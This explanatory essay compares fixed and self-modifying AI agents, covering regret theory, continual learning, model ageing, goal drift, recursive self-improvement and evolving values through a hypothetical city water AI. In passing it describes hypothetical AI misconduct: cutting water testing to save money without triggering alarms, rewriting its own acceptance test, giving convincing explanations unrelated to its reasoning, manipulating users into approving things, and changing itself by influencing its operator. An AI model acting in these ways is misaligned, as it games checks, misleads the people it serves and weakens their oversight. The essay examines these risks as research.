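# Is it riskier to leave an agent unchanged or to let it modify itself?

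## What is being compared

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own program, methods, memory or goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People modify themselves when they break a habit, and companies when they rewrite their charters. Most of the literature is about software agents, since a program with access to its own code could rewrite any part of itself, and do it often. The alternative is a fixed agent, which keeps the same program and goals but may still take in new information. Researchers disagree about which is riskier.

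Leaving an agent unchanged is the cautious choice if its conditions also stay the same. If they change, rules that suited the old conditions can become harmful, and the agent will go on following them. An agent that modifies itself can adapt, but with each modification it could lose the values that made it worth having. Neither option is safe by default, and showing that one is dangerous does not show that the other is safer. The risks also depend on the length of time considered. An unchanged agent is very unlikely to become outdated in a week but very probably will in fifty years, by which time a self-modifying agent will have had thousands of chances to go wrong.

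Designers may not be able to choose whether an agent modifies itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent with a body or a network connection is part of the world it acts on, so it can also act on itself. Its examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) adds that an agent can modify itself indirectly, for example by influencing its operator, who then makes the change.

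### A city's water supply

Suppose a city puts an AI in charge of its water for several decades. The AI decides when to fill and draw down the reservoirs, how much to pump from wells, how to treat the water, which mains to repair first and how much to charge households. Its goal is to provide safe, affordable water to everyone in the city. Its knowledge, methods and goals could each stay fixed or change, and the consequences depend a good deal on which of them change.

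The AI's forecasts are part of its knowledge. If they were fixed, it would keep predicting rain, river flow and demand from the records it had when the city switched it on. Water engineers have long done something similar by assuming "stationarity", meaning that floods and droughts vary within a fixed range. A warming climate undermines this assumption by shifting the averages and extremes of rainfall, though people in the field dispute how far. *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* calls it premature to declare the assumption dead. An AI that revised its forecasts every year would not need to settle that dispute in advance.

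The AI's procedures include the order in which it opens valves, the dose of chlorine and the schedule of repairs. If these never change, the AI will eventually run new pumps and sensors by rules that suited the old ones. If it is allowed to revise them, it may find better routines, but it may also find that testing the water less often saves money without setting off an alarm.

It is harder to say what it would mean for the goal to stay fixed, because the standard for "safe" changes. In 2024 the EPA, the US environmental regulator, set enforceable limits of 4.0 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals. In May 2026 it proposed to withdraw the limits on several related chemicals and to give utilities until 2031 to meet the two it kept, according to Harvard EELP's *PFAS in Drinking Water* (2026), a law-school tracker of regulations. If the designers had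 defined "safe" for the AI as a table of limits from 2020, it would ignore everything since then. If they had defined it as "whatever the regulator requires", the AI would loosen its standard whenever the regulator did. If they had defined it as "water that does not make people ill", a new limit based on better toxicology would add to the AI's knowledge of how to meet its goal without changing the goal.

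"Affordable" is harder to define, since no laboratory test can settle what it means. One council may take it to mean a low average bill, and a later council may take it to mean that no household ever has its supply cut off over a debt. An AI that switches from the first aim to the second has changed its goal, even if its instructions still say "affordable".

### Knowledge, methods and goals in formal terms

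Everitt and colleagues draw the same lines mathematically. An agent has a belief, which gives the probability of each next observation. It has a policy, a rule that takes the whole history of actions and observations so far and returns the next action. And it has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In their model the utility of an entire future is a discounted sum over time steps,

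u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where uₜ is the utility at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later steps.

In the model, the agent can modify itself because each action consists of an act in the world and a choice of the policy that will pick the next action. An agent that always chooses its current policy again is non-modifying. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, which changes its goals and, through them, its behaviour.

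Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation, does not count as self-modification here. The program's behavior changes, but the rule that derives its behavior from its history stays the same. Likewise, a water AI that re-estimates rainfall every January, using a procedure its designers wrote, is still a fixed agent. A fixed agent that learns can therefore provide some of what people want from a changing one. The dispute is about the remaining cases, where the learning procedure or the goal no longer fits.

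### Where change comes from

An agent can change itself, but its developers can also change it. The city's contractor may install a newer model, or rewrite the AI's instructions after an election. Accumulated experience can change the agent too, and unlike the other two kinds of change, nobody has to approve it.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how experience can shift all three layers in agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. Such agents store notes and summarise them repeatedly. Over many summaries, a user's liking for mildly spicy food can turn into a love of very spicy food, which is a change in knowledge. A clumsy workaround that succeeded once can become the standard procedure. Biases that build up in the notes can also pull behaviour away from the original instructions, which in effect changes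 the goal. The same could happen to a water AI. Its note that "the hill district accepted low pressure during the 2031 repairs" could be shortened to "the hill district accepts low pressure".

This kind of change is value drift when it alters an agent's values in a way that its earlier self neither intended nor would endorse. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this problem "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008). He described an AI that revises its code for various reasons and, through side effects, ends up with goals it did not start with. If the water AI's earlier self would have endorsed the later council's reading of "affordable" after hearing the reasons, the change is not value drift, however large it is.

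Goal preservation means keeping the same goals while abilities or methods change. It can fail through value lock-in, where a set of values becomes permanent or nearly so. For example, a water AI that defended the first council's idea of affordability against every later council would have preserved its goal perfectly. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes an option between drift and lock-in called moderated goal evolution, in which the agent may change even its top-level goals, but only at a limited pace.

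How well any of this works depends on how well the agent reasons. Real agents have bounded rationality, meaning that errors in choice, gaps in knowledge and a shortage of computing power limit their decisions. Tětek and colleagues study four such defects, all of which a water AI could easily have: an agent may sometimes fail to choose the best action, hold values slightly different from those of the people it serves, have a wrong picture of its environment, or give the future too much or too little weight relative to the present.

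### Why "unchanged" is a matter of degree

Suppose the city decides to play safe and freeze the AI. It has to say what it is freezing. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a persistent AI agent into five layers:

- the original training, which gives the model its general abilities;
- the later training that shapes its conduct, including what it refuses to do;
- a written self-description, which the agent reads at the start of its work and can sometimes edit;
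- its stored memories;
- any further changes to its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

These layers change at different speeds, and some are much easier to inspect than others. Anyone can read a self-description and compare it with last month's. A reviewer can read the memories too, but can't tell from reading them how strongly they will affect a decision. Changes to the weights show up mainly in behaviour.

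People usually call a model fixed when its weights are frozen, but its self-description and memories can still change. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), the same model used its software tools differently depending on which memories it held. The tools can change as well. If the water AI consults an outside weather service and the service replaces its forecasting model, the AI will pump differently the next day even though nobody has modified it.

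An agent's surroundings can also change while its program stays the same. *GLOVE* (2026), a paper on keeping an agent's memory in step with its environment, includes a simulated shop in which "warm color" at first means yellow and later means red. The instructions and pages look the same, so an agent that relies on its memory keeps choosing yellow, and only the poor results show that something is wrong. In the water case, the AI itself would cause some of the changes. Years of pumping would lower the water table, and its prices would lead households to save water and perhaps a brewery to leave town. After twenty years, the AI's program would be exactly the same, but it would be running a city it had partly shaped, and the same command to the same pump could have a different effect.

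This matters for rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of an agent after a change has gone wrong. Reinstalling last year's software doesn't remove the memories the agent has formed since then, unless someone restores its earlier memories too. No backup can undo physical effects on the world, such as a drained aquifer.

Guarding an agent's memory more strictly can also block legitimate updates. Lam and colleagues propose a filter that rejects any new memory that contradicts protected facts, but they concede that an over-strict filter could keep an agent from learning that a user has changed address. They leave how to tell drift from a legitimate update as an open problem. Much of the argument over fixed and changing agents is about the same problem, applied to values instead of addresses.

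### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification that also improves the process producing later improvements. Most changes to an agent leave that process unchanged. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes recursive self-improvement as getting "better at getting better". He contrasts it with a program that speeds up other programs and that someone then runs on its own code. The program becomes faster but no better at finding improvements. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains stop.

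The idea of a self-modifying agent is older than the software that implements it. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. The statistician I. J. Good gave the recursive version its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

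*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that Good offered no mathematics or algorithm for this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 on "seed AI" with shifting the emphasis from task performance to the capacity to improve. Around the same time, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will better serve its utility function. As late as 2015, Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical, with no working example.

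*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists several start-ups pursuing recursive self-improvement, including one named Recursive. The AI company Anthropic defines it in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". Anthropic reports that in its own engineering work, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

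Under that definition, much depends on how much humans still do. In October 2026, Conitzer was in a working group meant to list the conditions under which starting the process would make sense, and the members soon found that they had to define the process. They had to decide whether it counts if people still carry out some steps and AI only speeds up the rest, which already seemed to be happening, or if people only supply hardware and approve proposals they may not understand. The process also doesn't need a single "self". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a research arrangement spread across AI agents, people and automated tests, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, without implying anything about identity.

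It is more useful to distinguish changes by what they affect and how long they last. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. The water AI improves locally when it reworks its pumping plan halfway through a storm and keeps nothing afterwards. It adapts persistently when it saves the plan and uses it in later storms. Recursive development begins when it rewrites the test it uses to decide whether a new plan is good enough to save. A bad plan, once saved, does harm in every storm until someone removes it, while a bad test keeps letting the AI save new bad plans.

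*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agent that performs best today may not be the one that would build the best successors. A city that chose each new version of its AI by how well it delivered water that year would not be measuring how well that version could build the next one.

### The positions

Some argue that a fixed agent falls behind because the world changes, and any program left unrevised will eventually do worse than one that can revise itself. Goertzel holds that an agent's values should change too, but slowly enough that it doesn't become disoriented. Others answer that an agent can change its abilities and keep its goals, because if it judges each rewrite by its present goals, it has no reason to abandon them. Tětek and colleagues object that an agent that makes mistakes can corrupt its values by rewriting itself repeatedly. Some argue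 that a prudent AI would refuse to modify itself because its improved successor might not share its goals.

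## The argument that a fixed agent does worse as the world changes

An agent that keeps making a choice that is no longer right loses a little at every step. Mathematicians who study repeated decisions measure such losses as regret, the gap between how well an agent did and how well it could have done. The case against fixed agents depends on how one defines how well the agent could have done.

### Static and dynamic regret

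Suppose an agent chooses an action xₜ at each of T steps, and taking action x at step t costs fₜ(x). Static regret compares the agent's total cost with that of the best single action, picked in hindsight and kept throughout:

static regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

Dynamic regret compares it with the best action at each moment:

dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ minₓ fₜ(x)

If the costs never change, the two are equal. They separate as soon as the best action does.

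Say the water AI draws each day from either the river or the wells. At first the wells cost 1 unit a day more than the river. Halfway through, a factory upstream starts to pollute the river, which then costs 1 unit a day more than the wells. Over 1,000 days, an AI that sticks to either source pays 500 units extra. Its static regret is zero, because no other fixed choice would have done better, but its dynamic regret is 500. An AI that tracks the change, starting with the river and switching 20 days after the pollution begins, pays 20 extra. The fixed AI's extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the period, so over 2,000 days with one change in the middle it would be 1,000. The tracking AI's would still be 20, because it uses the more expensive source only during the delay.

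The example favors the tracking agent because the sources change only once in 1,000 days. If the two sources swapped places every 40 days, an AI with a 20-day delay would be wrong half the time, which is no better than never switching. If they swapped every 20 days, it would switch to each source just as that source went bad, and would be wrong about twice as often as an AI that never switched. In this set-up, tracking helps only if the agent notices a change in less than half the time before the next one.

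When the world changes, even the best fixed agent can fall short of the best action at every step. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which each action is a number x between −1 and 2. In the first half of the period the loss is x², so the best action is 0. In the second half it is x² − 2x, so the best action is 1. The best single action for the whole period is ½. Its loss is ¼ in the first half, when the best action's is 0, and −¾ in the second half, when the best action's is −1. The best fixed agent therefore does worse than the best action by ¼ per step, or T/4 over T steps, even though the world changes only once.

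### What change costs an agent that adapts

Noticing a change can also use up resources. The water AI could tell the river was getting worse because it was using the river. If the wells had become cheaper instead, it would have found out only by trying them now and then, and each trial might have been a waste.

The standard model of this difficulty is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces K slot machines with unknown average payouts between 0 and 1, and at each step sees only the payout of the machine just played. Regret is the payout lost over T steps compared with always playing the best machine. If the averages never change, known strategies keep regret to at most a constant times √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows.

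Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the averages move and capped the movement with a variation budget, V. At each step they take the largest change in any machine's average, and the sum of these changes may not exceed V. A budget of 1 allows one machine to jump from 0 to 1 overnight, or to creep up over the whole period. They proved that every strategy, however clever, has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least

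C · (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where C is a constant. For a given number of machines, this is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The proof constructs a hard case by dividing the T steps into batches of length Δ. In each batch one machine, drawn at random, pays ½ + ε on average, and the rest pay ½. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the advantage is roughly as small as the random noise in an average of Δ payouts, so the gambler cannot reliably find the good machine before the batch ends. The next batch has a new random draw, so the earlier evidence no longer helps. Compared with always playing the good machine, the gambler loses about ε per step, which comes to √Δ per batch and T/√Δ over all T/Δ batches.

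Shorter batches would increase the loss, but they use up the budget faster. Each redraw moves the averages by ε, so the total movement is about εT/Δ, or T/Δ^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives Δ = (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting that into T/√Δ gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives the same calculation with K included.

Over a million steps with a budget of 1, ignoring constants, the adapting gambler loses about 10,000, ten times the loss in a world that stays still. A gambler who never leaves a machine whose average collapses halfway through could lose several hundred thousand, so adapting is much the better choice in this case.

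The advantage shrinks as change speeds up. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the lower bound, and every strategy loses a steady amount per step. Besbes and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a tradeoff between remembering and forgetting. Keeping more old observations reduces the random error in the agent's estimates, but it also raises the risk that those observations are out of date.

### Agents that never stop learning

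Much of machine learning treats learning as a search for a solution, so a program that has mastered Go can stop learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the class of problems where stopping is a mistake. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and a problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

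The exact definition of "keep learning" starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. The basis might contain every possible setting of one neural network's weights. A learning rule picks a member of the set after each new experience. Some agents eventually settle on one behaviour and follow it from then on. A continual learning agent never settles, and in a continual problem every optimal agent is a continual learning agent.

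Their experiment uses ten small grid mazes with different walls and rewards. At every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the current maze is replaced by another, and the agent sees its position but not which maze it is in. The experiment compared two versions of Q-learning, both acting at random 15% of the time. One always moved its estimates 10% of the way toward each new result. The other gradually reduced that share to zero, which is sensible in a stable world because it lets the estimates settle. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more, a conclusion Abel and colleagues call "unsurprising".

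They also prove that the definition depends on the chosen basis. If the basis includes a behaviour that already has instructions for telling the mazes apart and switching between them, an agent can settle on that behaviour and lose nothing. The problem is then no longer continual, although neither the mazes nor the best possible score has changed. They reply that in practice the basis isn't arbitrary, because memory and computing power limit what designers can put in it.

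### Worlds bigger than the agent

Because an agent's memory is limited, the argument can apply even if the world stays the same. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) says that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may not be able to store the best fixed solution. If it can't, it should keep revising an approximate one. For example, a car's navigation system might have room for only one county's detailed map. Even if the roads don't change during a long drive, the system should keep replacing the map as the car enters new counties.

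*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two marks of a big world: extra capacity never brings diminishing returns, and the best agent of limited capacity never stops learning. *The World Is Bigger!* (December 2025), by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, gives the big world hypothesis a mathematical form by placing the agent inside its environment. The environment is in effect an endless computer that can run any program. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change by a simple rule. In this example, the agent is a finite patch of the grid, so it remains smaller than its world however much it grows.

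Their agent seeks "interactivity", which they define as

K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K is the length of the shortest program that would produce a given sequence. The first term measures how complex the agent's future behaviour is, and the second measures how complex it remains once the agent's past is known. Interactivity is therefore high when behaviour is complex but predictable from the agent's past. No program can compute K in general, so they estimate interactivity by taking the prediction errors of a frozen predictor and subtracting the errors of a copy that keeps learning. They prove that an agent maximising interactivity is limited by its finite capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

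The proof covers only agents whose goal is interactivity, a measure designed to reward continued learning. If the predictor stops changing, the two sets of errors are identical and the score is zero. A water AI's goal is to supply clean, affordable water, and the theorem does not show that it would supply less of it if it stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other goal-directed behaviour, but they do not prove it.

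*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) considers a more ordinary goal. A decision-maker with limited memory must learn which action suits the state of the world. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, the loss from limited memory vanishes. If it grows no faster, the loss persists and eventually gets worse. Limited capacity can therefore harm an agent that only wants to choose well, but this alone does not show that the agent should rewrite itself.

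### How fixed models age

These theorems concern worst cases and idealised worlds. Language models offer a practical test, because developers train them on text up to some date and people keep using them after that date.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models, each with 411 million weights, on single years of web text. They drew on three large collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and gave every model the same design and the same amount of text. They then tested each model on every year in its collection and calculated

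excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the error of a model trained on year s in predicting text from year t. Subtracting the error of a model trained on year t itself allows for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It also grew faster when old models met new text than when new models met old text, which is the direction that matters for a model in use.

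These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and predicting web text is not useful in itself. The team also tried a practical task, matching descriptions of software vulnerabilities to their root causes. They gave an existing language model a fixed number of labelled examples, drawn either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone. Excluding the older examples improved accuracy on the following year's cases every time, by a modest 2.63 percentage points on average.

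Large models show a less consistent pattern. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without web access, on dated questions. As the dates got later, both versions got worse at identifying which paper a scientific passage cites, but better at answering questions about news from 2007 to 2020. All that news predates the models, so a score that varies with the question's date does not by itself show ageing. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line with the guideline's year, with no sharp drop where the training data ended. This is likely because people have had longer to cite older guidelines, so models see them more often in training. Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing scores before and after a training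 cutoff cannot by itself separate skill from recent knowledge or from answers that leaked into the training data.

Fixed classifiers do worse on malware, because attackers alter their programs partly to evade detection. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, sorted 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, dated between 2005 and 2020, by date into batches of 50. The classifiers had to identify which family each sample belonged to. A fixed classifier learned from the first batch and was tested on all the later ones, while a retrained classifier learned afresh from part of each batch. Across four types of classifier, the best average accuracy without retraining was 84.16%, and the worst with retraining was 93.34%.

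The size of that gap partly reflects the study's design. Each classifier learned from only 30 samples of each family, far fewer than a commercial scanner would use, and the team tuned its settings on the test data, which inflates all the scores. The team also tried retraining only when a statistical check suggested that the malware had changed. For one type of classifier, this approach scored 94.80%, compared with 82.48% for the fixed version and 96.66% for constant retraining. It required less than half as much retraining as the constant approach.

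Updating doesn't always restore a model's original performance, even when it helps. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fixed fraud detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right. The best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period.

A fixed agent may still take in new information, so a fair test should give it some. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and put them to eight models, including GPT-4. Without access to news, the models' average accuracy fell over the period from 64.68% to 50.74% on true-or-false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple choice, partly because some models increasingly refused to answer. Recent articles helped, but accuracy still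 declined over time. For most models, it declined even when Dai and colleagues supplied the article containing the answer, although accuracy then approached 90%. They suspect that the models read new facts less well because their internal picture of the world was outdated. The models are old, but the result suggests that new information may not fully make up for outdated training. Letting an agent store that information can also cause problems, since *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights can degrade as their memories drift.

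### The objection that a fixed program can learn

None of this shows that an agent has to rewrite itself to cope with a changing world. The Q-learning program that did well in the mazes never modified itself, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and a fixed program with a good learning rule may be enough.

The mathematics gives this objection a good deal of support. Besbes and colleagues describe a simple procedure that takes an algorithm designed to compete with the best fixed action and restarts it every Δ steps. Its dynamic regret is at most

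(T/Δ) · G(Δ) + 2ΔV

with T/Δ rounded up, where G(Δ) is the algorithm's static regret over one stretch. Frequent restarts increase the first term, because the agent keeps relearning what it knew. Rare restarts increase the second, because it relies on old evidence for too long. If G(Δ) is of order √Δ, choosing Δ near (T/V)^(2/3) gives a total of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). For the problems they study, that matches the lower bound that no strategy can beat. A program that never changes a line of its own code is thus, up to a constant factor, as good as any.

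The procedure needs the right interval Δ, which depends on how much the world will change. For a million steps and a budget V of 1, the best interval is about 10,000 steps, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 30,000, leaving out constants. If V turns out to be 1,000, the best interval would have been about 100 steps. With the old interval, the upper bound on the loss becomes 20 million. If the agent can lose at most 1 per step, it can't lose more than a million in total, so this bound is useless.

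A designer could add a rule that estimates V and adjusts the interval, but working without advance knowledge has its own drawback. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a policy that keeps its losses low when nothing changes must have larger losses when an option it has stopped trying improves. Compared with policies told in advance how much change to expect, a single policy for all cases incurs a penalty that grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of options. This penalty applies whether or not an agent modifies itself, so it doesn't favour self-modification. Abel and colleagues define an agent as a function from its history to its next action, and that definition covers programs that rewrite themselves in response to experience as well as those that don't.

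A better reply is that a real fixed program, unlike a theoretical one, can't contain a learning rule for every possible future, because its memory is finite and its designers have to think of the rules beforehand. An agent that can replace its methods could drop those it no longer needs and use the space for others, as the navigation system does with its maps. Learning rules can also stop working. When Lewandowski and colleagues tested their interactivity-seeking agent with a standard type of deep network, its performance collapsed even though its learning rule was still running.

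Yet a simpler, linear network with an equally fixed learning rule kept working in the same test, and did better as the researchers made it larger. In that case, a better original design solved the problem. Self-modification also doesn't give an agent more memory, and an agent too small to model its world may be too small to judge which rewrite would help. In the malware and fraud studies, people or a procedure they had written decided when to retrain. Those results are good evidence for updating an agent, but they don't show that the agent should update itself.

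### From methods to goals

The argument applies most clearly to an agent's knowledge. It also applies to the agent's methods when the learning rule its designers chose no longer suits the world, or when the agent cannot store every method it will need. The ageing studies do not settle how often either happens. In the malware and fraud studies, running the old learning procedure on new data was enough to recover at least part of the lost performance.

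The argument does not extend to goals in the same way, because regret is measured against a goal. In the bandit problem, the payouts change, but the gambler wants high payouts throughout. Abel and colleagues likewise assume that one reward function captures the agent's whole purpose. When a new pollutant appears in the river, the water AI can judge a new treatment by the goal it already has.

Now suppose the later council rules out cutting families off over debt, and the AI keeps minimising the average bill. Its regret may be zero by the old standard, even though by the new one it is failing every family it cuts off. The formulas can measure the loss under either standard, but they cannot determine which standard the AI should meet. Goertzel's view that fixed values themselves become unfit for new conditions therefore needs a different argument.

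## The argument that values should change too, at a limited pace

The formulas for regret take the goal as given. Some researchers think this is too risky for an agent in a changing world. People have to write a goal in the vocabulary of their own day, and if it never changes, it may eventually require things that none of them wanted. Goertzel has worked out a detailed alternative that lets goals change but limits how fast they can do so.

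### When the words of a goal stop fitting

Suppose the later council writes into the water AI's goal that it must never cut a family off over a debt. At the time, a household's supply is either on or off. Some years later the AI fits a remote valve at every house and can then reduce a debtor's supply to a trickle that takes ten minutes to fill a kettle. It is unclear whether that counts as cutting the family off. The councillors never considered this case, because the option did not exist until the AI created it.

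In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) calls this kind of failure the extended frame problem. The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how a reasoning program can work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The extended version is that any fixed encoding of values will fit poorly in situations that the AI's own operation creates, because nobody can list in advance what will matter in a world that doesn't exist yet.

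One of Spizzirri's examples is transparency. Designers train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The AI then becomes good enough to write clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the training did not distinguish between the two. Another example is consent. Designers train an assistant to get explicit approval before it does anything consequential. Users come to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to help and its training has favoured whatever builds trust. They then approve things they would never have approved otherwise, so their approval may not be free consent.

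Retraining on fresh data may not help, since people give their new judgments in the old vocabulary. Raters who learned to mark clear explanations as transparent will keep doing so. Spizzirri writes that regular retraining "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri instead proposes an "open" specification, under which the AI stays in continuous contact with people's moral arguments and can revise both its target and the concepts it uses to interpret the target. Spizzirri thinks an autonomous system whose abilities outgrow its instructions needs this kind of specification, though a narrow tool under outside supervision does not.

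These are real problems, but it isn't clear that anyone's values change in them. People who asked for explanations presumably wanted true ones all along, and the training captured that preference badly. Courts were setting aside gifts obtained through undue influence long before computers existed. On this reading, the AI needs a better account of values that have stayed the same. The trickle valve is a harder case, because the councillors who voted for the ban might disagree about whether a trickle is acceptable, and there may be no fact about what they collectively meant.

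Spizzirri concedes that an open specification has its own dangers. The AI's values could diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to detect, someone could manipulate the process, and checking that it works is at least as hard as checking a fixed goal. Spizzirri replies that people can watch values develop and intervene, as they do with children. The comparison may not carry over well to AI, because adults have been children themselves and for many years are stronger and better informed than the children they correct.

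Even an agent that only updates its facts can become unable to apply a fixed goal. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes how this can happen. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists, and its utility function assigns numbers to states of the world as that model describes them. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old states may not appear in the new model, in which case the utility function no longer applies to anything.

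For example, the water AI's first model might treat the river and the groundwater as separate stores, and its goal might include taking nothing from the river in August. A better model treats them as one connected body, in which pumping a well in June lowers the river in August. The AI could then interpret its old goal in two ways, each of which preserves the goal in some sense. It could count only the water it draws from the channel, but then its wells may drain the river. Or it could count every litre that would otherwise have reached the river, and then it may have to shut the wells in June.

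De Blanc suggested finding the translation under which the AI's old and new models behave most alike, then using it to carry the old utilities over to the new model. This gives a definite answer, though not necessarily the one the designers would have chosen. Preserving a goal can therefore require rewriting it. If the designers forbid any edit to the goal, the AI must either keep an instruction it cannot apply or reject the better model.

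### A model of people whose values move

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put numbers on the cost of holding people to their old values. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. They represent values as a point in space. At any moment some point E suits current conditions best, and E moves as conditions change. A user's values, V, move toward E as the user learns from experience. The assistant keeps its own picture of the user's values, M, and updates it toward V. Because the user relies on an assistant that acts on this picture, the assistant also pulls the user toward M. For a single user, leaving out random variation and the influence of friends, the equations are

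change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the user learns from conditions, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they admit this is not the term's usual meaning.

If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing it by a distance of

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

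With the model's default values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for λ, and a speed of 0.002 per step, a user whose assistant has no pull trails by 0.04. An α of 0.1 doubles that to 0.08, and an α of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. The assistant's picture trails the user by a further v/λ, or 0.02, whatever the value of α. Users in the model rely on an assistant according to how well it matches them, so a user who has fallen far behind sees as good a match as ever and keeps relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

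Their standard simulation has 1,000 users whose values have 60 dimensions. When E drifted, users with a stronger pull from their assistants ended up worse off. The team also shifted E suddenly by 0.8 and measured how long users took to regain 90% of their earlier utility. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a shorter run with a jump of 1.5, users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum and kept using their assistants heavily.

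Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in, but their equations imply a long delay. Once E stops moving, the assistant's picture of the user eventually becomes accurate and the pull disappears. With the default learning rates, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 32 steps if α is 0.1 and about every 89 steps if α is 0.5. The shorter run lasted only 150 steps. The delay could still amount to lock-in if new shocks kept arriving before people recovered from the last one. It could also affect society as a whole, because in one extension of the model E partly follows what the population already values, and the assistants then slow changes in society's norms as well as in each user's values.

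The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever a user has fallen behind. On its own, this left the assistant's picture near the old values, and users moved partway back once the pull returned. Speeding up the assistant's learning at the same time largely prevented this. Both adjustments depend on knowing how far the user is from E, which nobody can measure directly, so a real assistant would need a substitute signal.

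The conclusion also depends on what E stands for. The model scores people by their distance from E, so anything that slows their movement toward E counts as a harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can push values in a bad direction, for example toward weaker human rights, and that assistants which held people to their old values might then protect them. The model does not distinguish this protection from harmful delay.

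It is also doubtful whether the model supports changing an AI's goals at all. The assistant's goal, acting on its user's values, stays the same throughout. It does harm because its estimate of those values is out of date and it influences the user. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the user's lag from 0.24 to 0.08, which is a reason to revise the estimate faster.

### Telling a change of mind from a slip

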